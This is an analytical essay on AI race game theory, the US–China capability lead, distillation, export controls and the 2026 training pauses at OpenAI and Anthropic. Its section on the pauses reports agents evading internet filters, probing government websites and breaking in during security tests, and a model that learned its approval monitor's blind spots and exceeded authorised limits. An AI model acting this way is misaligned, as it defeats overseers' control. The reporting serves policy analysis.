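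Both states' beliefs matter, not only the laggard's. If the two states are level and one puts the cost at 5 while the other puts it at 1, the second races regardless, and the first then prefers to race too. An agreement therefore requires both governments to be afraid. If just one is, it will pause only when it is afraid enough to do so alone.

Roussel and colleagues think fear is spreading, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The polls are of Americans, not the officials who would decide, and Trump has since revoked the Biden executive order they cite as a sign of political action. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay about the model, they concede that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

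### Races with many rounds

In the RAND and Roussel models, each state chooses only once. Real governments and companies can watch each other and change course, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which countries choose again each round until one succeeds. The countries benefit from ordinary AI progress in every round before that. In this version, they can agree to be careful, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement.

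Suppose c is 1, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without a winner, a country earns 1 if both are careful and 0.5 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns 1.5 and the other earns nothing. With these invented numbers, the threat of punishment keeps both countries careful as long as the chance that somebody succeeds in a round is below one half. Above that, the game will probably end before the punishment has reduced the cheater's earnings by much.

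People who want a pause just before AI can build its own successors want rivals to stop when the finish looks close, which is when the threat of future punishment is weakest. But the danger may also look greatest then. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a series of such games to include accumulating risks and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Whether they do depends largely on who bears the risk. In the repeated game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the accumulated risk falls only on the company that wins, so a company can protect itself by being careful alone. It could not do that if a rival's accident would kill everyone.

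In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would stop without an agreement. Each firm can stop only once, and each sees immediately when the other does. A firm continues as long as progress raises its profits at a proportional rate higher than the risk per unit of time of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. Competition delays the stop because progress also takes customers from the rival. In one of their examples, firms that always split the market evenly would stop when the risk reached 0.3 per unit of time, while firms that fight over market share might continue until it reached 0.8. Both figures are very high. The firms still stop because each knows that the other will see it stop and then prefer to stop too.

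Never stopping can become stable if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each has too little confidence that its rival is rational. Disaster is then certain. Faster detection does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which firms can choose any speed and can resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. In the strategy they call pacing, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that seeks only profit may therefore pause for as long as its lead lasts, as Amodei wants the United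 States to do.

This strategy works only if the risk of disaster is high enough. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race, and safety research moves at half their maximum speed. Firms that keep pace with safety research then give up 5 percentage points of growth a year, which is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster, averaged in a suitable way, is at least 5 percent a year. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of their speed, a risk of 1 percent a year would be enough. Racing is also stable for some range of risks above the minimum, but not at higher risks. The model's only cost of a disaster is lost profits, so firms that also cared about other people would find pacing easier to sustain.

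Pacing is also harder if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. Knowing rivals' capabilities helps when firms can use that knowledge to hold back in response to a rival's restraint.

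### From payoffs to months

These models show under what conditions rivals would want to stop, but very little about how long they would stay stopped. RAND's single-round game and Roussel's include no dates. When both of Roussel's states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and gets the full benefit, but does so safely. The "moratorium" is a careful race in which no time is lost, so the model cannot be used to compare the benefit of an extra year of safety research with the losses from delay.

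Roussel and colleagues also use a single number for both the speed a state gains by racing and the risk it takes, so with no risk there is no gain in speed. Their model therefore can't represent a government that expects to race quickly and safely, as Trump's appears to.

Fudenberg and Koh's model includes time, but someone would have to measure the risk of disaster before using its results to set the length of a pause. If the dividing line between racing and pacing is a risk of 5 percent a year, and experts' estimates run from 1 to 20 percent, the model can support either choice.

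Most of these models have two players who know each other's payoffs. That simplification is reasonable for the United States and China, but not for the American companies, several of which are close together in the race. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic and say the main argument of *Racing to Ruin* can be extended to any number of firms, as long as each immediately sees when another stops.

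Treating a country as one player also leaves out its domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president must think about an election every four years, which may lead him to a choice that is bad for the country in the long run. Even if a treaty would benefit the United States over ten years, the party that signs it could lose the next election because of it. In China, too, the Communist Party, the army and the AI companies may want different things.

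Neither Roussel's group nor Fudenberg and Koh account for the possibility that a follower slows down because the leader has stopped producing AI models it can learn from, though this slowdown could double the length of a pause. Abraham and colleagues say they left out the advantages of coming second. No one has established how likely a country with a seven-month lead is to win, so we can't tell which row of Roussel's table describes the United States today.

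## How far ahead the leading developers are, and how fast a lead shrinks

The usual estimate of the American lead over China comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into one score. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average. Even without a pause, the gap has varied from four months to fourteen. A government that planned a five-month pause based on the average could start it when the lead was only four months.

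### Why the estimates disagree

Other measurements give different gaps, mostly because they compare different things. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the summer of 2026 it found that the best Chinese models of this kind performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

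Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Epoch put one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. These gaps may overstate how far behind China is, because Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves, a trend described in Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

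Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent in March 2026, down from 17 percent in 2023. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) takes this as a sign that American leadership has weakened. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It is a difference in scores and can't be read as a number of months. If the best model scored 1,500, the gap would be about 40 points, and under Arena's scoring system people would prefer the American answer in about 56 percent of comparisons. Many models already handle everyday requests well, so they can score almost equally on Arena while harder tests show a gap of months.

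Among estimates measured in months, the lowest is two to three, from Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (spring 2026). That is less than the smallest gap on Epoch's index. The date of measurement may explain part of the difference. The newsletter scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows again when an American company releases the next one.

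These comparisons all use models that outsiders can test, so they miss any model that a company has finished but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and learned of three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October. ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their most capable models for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months, the middle of Amodei's range.

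Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not establish how long the leader could stop. Scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Epoch's seven months is a backward-looking gap. Someone planning a pause needs the forward-looking gap, which nobody can observe in advance because it depends on how fast the follower moves after the leader stops.

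### The gaps between American companies

Public test results are consistent with Amodei's claim that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, the most of any public model, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. If Kimi was six to nine months behind Anthropic, those three companies were less far behind.

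The ranking may be different if unreleased models are counted. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google had an equally good model they hadn't released. A company considering a pause on its own would have to guess how its rivals' unreleased models compared with its own.

Anthropic's American rivals would also be much harder to hold off than its Chinese ones. If Anthropic stopped releasing models, a Chinese laboratory would have no new ones to copy and would have to close the remaining gap with few chips. OpenAI and Google have plenty of chips and train frontier models themselves, so they would depend much less on copying. A three-month lead over them would probably last about three months, while a seven-month lead over China may last longer than seven.

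### What sixteen times the compute is worth

IFP estimated in October 2026 how far behind China would be if only compute mattered. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP infers that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, though the evidence is scarce and the estimate relies on cases such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. The remaining 6.5 months match the lag that IFP observes.

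These figures imply that each doubling of the compute advantage is worth a little over three months, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings (13 / 4 = 3.25). Training compute has doubled only about every six months. The difference probably reflects better methods, which let a follower reach an old level of capability with fewer chips than the leader needed. At 3.25 months per doubling, 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or four times the compute. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

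The table applies the same rate to other ratios. It is a rough guide because it extrapolates from one estimate to ratios that nobody has observed.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 16 | 13 months |
| 28 | 16 months |
| 170 | 24 months |

Both the compute ratio and the lead gained from each doubling of compute are uncertain. Parrack's count of about nine times China's compute would imply a lead of about ten months. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for a tenfold advantage, or about 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. If 7.2 months were right, 16 times the compute would give a lead of more than two years, and much more of Chinese companies' present position would be due to copying or to their own ingenuity.

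### How followers save effort by staying close

Distillation is only one way to benefit from being second. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and needs far less effort to keep up. A laboratory a few months behind can use efficient methods that the leaders have already shown to work, read what they publish, or steal their secrets.

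Chinese companies also save money by buying late. American companies pay a premium for the newest training data and for practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and the suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter aiproem, describes how the gap narrows once an exclusive deal ends and Chinese companies buy the material and train on it. For such reasons, ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole saves China slightly more than 6.5 months, so China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

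Distillation has become more useful because training has changed. American companies now spend over half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different solutions to a problem and learns from the successes. A follower can skip much of this compute-intensive search by training on solutions that an American model has already found. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. This shows that distillation works well for a small model with unrestricted access to its teacher, but not how many months Chinese companies gain from distilling Claude.

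If Anthropic's figures are right, Chinese companies query its models on a large scale. In April testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the companies learned from them.

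Nathan Lambert thinks the benefits of distillation are uneven. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he says that distillation can greatly improve a particular skill, especially for a laboratory without a full training process for that skill, but that most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. Moonshot says the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's architecture.

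IFP calculates that compute should give a 13-month lead, but the actual lead is half as long. Distillation is a good candidate for what closes the gap, but Chinese companies may also be using their chips better, and IFP's calculation can't identify the cause. ChinaTalk doubts the second explanation, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and should therefore find more ways to use compute efficiently.

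### Would a follower slow down with less to copy?

If American companies stopped training and released nothing new, China would still have their last models to learn from. China would need about seven months to catch up if copying kept working as well as it does now, or the 13 to 14 months implied by its own compute if copying stopped helping at once. The truth is probably in between, since the last American models would be a good source of training data at first and a worse one as Chinese models approached them. The AI Futures Project's guess of about a year fits this range.

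Zhang Yiming, founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, seems to agree that copying has a limit. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation can narrow the gap but makes it hard to overtake. Because of the same limit, Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier very far, and mtslive makes a similar argument in *America First*.

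There is now some direct evidence that followers slow down when they have less to copy. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking accounts they suspected of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. An anonymous source told Reuters that Z.ai then missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). This is only one delay, reported by one source.

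Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger. If that's true, a laboratory cut off from American models can still make progress by its own methods.

Distillers may also get around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of these resellers also sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on that reasoning. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a customer can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. A follower can copy those actions without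 seeing the reasoning behind them, then run the code to check whether they worked.

China also has plenty of people capable of original work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek invented a widely admired method for making models use less memory. However, Qian notes that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

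A long pause might also give a follower more reason to shift its chips to finding new methods, because it would have nobody ahead to copy. The Hindustan Times article suggests that American laboratories might come to regret cutting off access because doing so could have the same effect.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis is the most direct attempt to work out what Chinese developers would do if the United States slowed down. It considers two scenarios. In one, American companies accept limits on their inputs or methods, such as less compute for research or a ban on using AI to automate it. In the other, they keep building models at full speed but wait longer before releasing each one.

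ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would erase a large part of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the previous one, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. At IFP's rate, American companies would lose about three months if they gave up half their compute for capability research, and 6.5 months if they gave up three quarters.

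This reassurance doesn't apply to very strict limits. In the AI Futures Project's example of pacing, companies may spend at most 5 percent of their compute on capability work. If they now spend half, that is a tenfold cut, which would remove about 11 of the 13 months of lead that their compute gives them. The loss might grow over time, because companies also use compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. However, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and they too have to use some of their chips to serve customers.

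METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a ban on automated research would slow the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the company's speedup since October 2025 at about 1.9 times and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI. Without that help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. A Chinese rival still moving at the old pace wouldn't catch up, but it would if AI had sped up its research by more than 1.2 times. Nobody outside China has measured that speedup. A real ban would probably cover only some uses of AI, and so would slow Anthropic by less.

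According to ChinaTalk, longer delays before release would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, because followers would have less to copy. Suppose learning from American models is worth about six months to China. If American laboratories waited six months longer to release their models, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of models to learn from.

Suppose, using the article's estimates, that American companies now hold back their best models for two months before release, and that Chinese companies need another seven months to match them. China is then nine months behind. If the Americans held each model back for six months longer, China would need 15 months to catch up by copying but only 13 or 14 by relying on its own efforts. The true lead would therefore grow by four or five months.

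To the public, China would appear to be catching up while it was falling further behind. Chinese models would come out only five or six months after the American models they matched, instead of seven, because the Americans had delayed their releases. Measurements based on release dates, like Epoch's, would therefore show a shrinking gap, and officials who relied on them might end the delays for the wrong reason.

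The companies would lose some revenue in both scenarios, but ChinaTalk argues that it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* disagrees, arguing that a company that delays a model by six months gives its rivals more customers, data and income as well as six months of development, so repeated small delays could add up to a lost lead. That is a serious danger between American companies, but the argument is weaker for China, whose six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

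ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead more easily than many people think, and that it could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. The argument is strongest for delayed releases and mild limits on compute. It is weaker for a complete halt, which would eventually use up the lead.

### Making the lead longer

Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, and Amodei expects a wider one over three to five years. Both leads depend on tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

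Export controls work by widening the compute gap. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and closed a route through foreign affiliates in 2023, so many Chinese companies rented the same chips in data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth, as Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required many overseas data centres to get an American licence before providing large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*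 (2026).

At IFP's rate, if China lost all its rented compute, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21, which would add little more than a month to the lead. If China lost its smuggled chips too, the advantage would be about 28 times and the total gain would be two to three months. Closing the rental route will matter more later, though, because IFP expects China to rely more on renting in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's forecast that by the end of that year remote access will provide the equivalent of 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of a total of 8.8 million.

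Some companies would lose much more than the national average. Moonshot rents most of its compute, preferably from overseas providers. According to The Business Times' sources, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all access to foreign compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fall back on stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

Action against distillation should take effect faster than restrictions on remote compute, because it interferes with the later stage of training, when companies refine a model between major releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that restrictions on remote compute would mainly affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models. By IFP's figures, ending distillation would also have the larger effect. Ending it completely would lengthen the lead from 6.5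 months to 13, and removing China's rented and smuggled chips as well would bring it to about 16.

Anthropic's lower figure of 12 months is therefore plausible, but only if the safeguards work almost perfectly. Its upper figure of 24 months is much harder to reach, because at IFP's rate it would require about 170 times China's compute even without any distillation. Anthropic has reason to expect more from its compute, because it thinks as models do more of the research, the company with more chips will also find better methods. China also produces few chips of its own. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

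Critics point out that chip controls haven't lengthened the lead so far. Asia Society observes that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. This is a fair objection to promises of a long lead from chip controls alone, but the gap might have shrunk further without them. Many of the controls were also evaded. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the rules. Enforcement can have large effects. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

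Heim also argues that controls restrict a whole industry more than any single model. A country with few chips can still gather enough to train one excellent model but will struggle to serve it to millions of people or run thousands of experiments. He therefore predicted in April 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but it didn't on Epoch's index.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects most of Anthropic's case in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. In January 2025, Amodei put the decisive window at 2026 to 2027, and Anthropic has since moved it to 2028. Ding has studied how electricity and other general technologies spread, and found that they changed armies and economies over decades. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters little, and export controls may mostly encourage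 China to build its own chip industry. His argument depends on AI spreading about as slowly as electricity did. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development within two years has little reason to accept that.

Ding adds that tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation on safety, especially if checking compliance with an agreement depends on devices built into the chips. So measures that give the United States more time to pause alone might make it harder to pause together with China.

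Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for seeing whether China's domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Huawei has brought forward a training chip to the first quarter of that year. The AI Futures Project had earlier argued in *Why America Wins* that the American compute lead would last through 2027 even if enforcement stayed poor and China pooled nearly all of its chips while American companies kept theirs apart.

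### A month of lead when progress speeds up

METR estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before. If the frontier moves twice as fast and a follower still arrives seven months later, the gap between them equals fourteen months of progress at the old pace.

The gap may also grow by more than the usual measurements show. Suppose the leader doubles its pace for a year while a follower seven months behind continues at the old one. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the follower 12, so the follower would then need 19 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level, up from 7. But the leader was at the follower's level only nine and a half months earlier, so the backward-looking gap that Epoch measures would grow by just two and a half months.

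The gap is unlikely to grow that much, because each American release gives Chinese companies some of the same speedup. They can distil the new model or use it to write code for their own research. Anthropic withholds its newest models, so it may keep more of the speedup than it would if it released them at once.

The faster pace also means that a leader that pauses for a month now forgoes about as much progress as it would have made in two months at the old pace. This makes each month of delay more valuable to people who want more time for safety research, and more harmful in the view of people who fear losing the lead.

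METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that the company's recent progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, Infobae reports. The estimate may be too high, because the measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR could also have underestimated the future speedup if AI takes over more of the research.

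The acceleration is also hard for outsiders to see. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that a single jump in spring 2026, with an otherwise unchanged pace, could explain the results from public models alone. The faster trend became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "road map" for going faster, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Withholding this evidence helps protect Anthropic's lead, but it leaves governments and rivals less able to judge how long the lead would last if Anthropic stopped.

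## What happened to the firms that slowed down in 2026

American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses alone should soon start losing customers and investors to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at least five times between them in 2026. The table lists these slowdowns in the order they became public.

| Company and date | What it held back | Why | For how long |
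|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and external cyber evaluations | Probably its models' break-ins during security tests | Several weeks |
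| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past limits on its internet access | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | No incident, but a wish for better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

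None of these was a halt to all capability research.

### What OpenAI stopped

The August pause grew out of the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece and restarted what it could secure. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

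OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Other work took longer to recover. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

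Much of the company's research continued despite the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, around the time of the pause. That figure may make the pause look milder than it was, because researchers waiting for a large training run can still start many small experiments.

OpenAI's September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the filters meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for restarting, and would do so only once it was confident in additional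 safeguards.

About a week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. This was probably OpenAI's most commercially serious decision, because it held back a product close to release. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, but restricted access at first.

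Before August, OpenAI had already paused internal use of one model that could work for long periods. It had found that such a model can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions, and it rebuilt the safeguards.

### The "real competitive cost"

On 30 November OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit (2026). It was arguing for common industry standards at the time, and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable ones. OpenAI had an interest in saying that the pause hurt it, because the more a pause sets a firm back, the stronger the argument for making every firm pause.

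The few public numbers about customers show no loss. Ramp, a corporate payment card company, found that about 13 percent of businesses' AI spending went to Astra and 8 percent to Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on the German stock market site aktiencheck.de. Astra came out less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the August pause.

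Anthropic's revenue is evidence for the same conclusion. It grew by 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third, when both of OpenAI's training pauses took place. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He blames unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and the quality of Astra. He also mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer.

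OpenAI seems to have gained on Anthropic while OpenAI was pausing, but this is weak evidence that the pauses did it no harm. It might have gained more without them, and the models it was selling in September had finished most of their training before the pauses began. Any damage from the September pause would appear months later, as a weaker or delayed model. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside the company knows how many customers it would have won in October.

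The effect on research is easier to estimate. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves five-sixths of them to run the models. If the same overhead applied to all of OpenAI's compute, IFP's rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute would put the loss at a little under one month, which is more than the loss from a two-week pause. The true loss must be smaller because the system covers only part of the company's work, but permanent safeguards may set a developer back about as much as a short pause does.

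OpenAI's rivals were also holding back. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back models, and the heads of Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in both companies, had said they were content to let others lead at the frontier. A company loses less by pausing when its competitors are also moving slowly, so we can learn little from August about what would happen to a company that stopped while everyone else sped up.

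Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for the lull. The companies may have wanted to limit their spending before selling shares to the public, or they may have run short of compute. In either case, they would have given up very little by calling the slowdown a safety measure, because they were going to slow down anyway. But these explanations probably don't fully account for the lull, because OpenAI described in detail what it stopped and why. The incidents were real, and an outside company was the victim of one.

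### What Anthropic stopped

In mid-August, Anthropic appeared to be carrying on. On 14 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause some training environments and keep training in the rest. But the mid-August announcements made Anthropic and OpenAI look more different than they were.

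Of the five slowdowns, only Anthropic's delay of pretraining did not follow an incident. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January to better protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to improve alignment. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then.

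The delay came with other measures that may slow Anthropic for longer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

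Customers would have noticed little of this, because the delay left Anthropic's current products unchanged, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it was selling the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's index when it announced that the next generation would be late. That made it easier to slow down, and the company's share of spending in December would be almost no guide to how much the delay hurt it.

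It is unclear whether the delay Amodei described was news to investors. Five weeks earlier, on 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus disclosing that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this to protect model weights from theft. If this was the same delay, anyone who had read the prospectus already knew most of what Amodei said about it. If it was a separate delay, Anthropic had put off frontier training twice within a few months.

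### Why one day's share price proves little

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, up 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. The closing price can't show that investors reward companies for slowing down, or even that they don't punish them.

MSCI, which compiles stock market indices, was also adding the shares to its global indices at the close of trading that day, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a second article on aktiencheck.de, notes that this forces index funds to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, reports of a coming announcement about encryption, and a general recovery in technology shares.

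The timing fits these explanations at least as well. Nolan reports that the announcement came before the market opened. The shares opened at $96.71, about 5 percent above Friday's close of $91.88, and roughly two-thirds of the day's gain came after that. Investors can take hours to decide what news means, but index fund buying could also explain why the price kept climbing until the close.

The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were also very volatile. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, below the $83 offering price, then rose 24 percent by Friday's close, before Amodei had published anything.

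The effect of a six-week delay is too small to see in movements of this size. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and did no other harm, the company would be worth about 1 percent less, or some $13 billion, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Its market value rose by about $190 billion that day. The loss would be larger if customers left for good, but it would have to be many times larger to be detectable.

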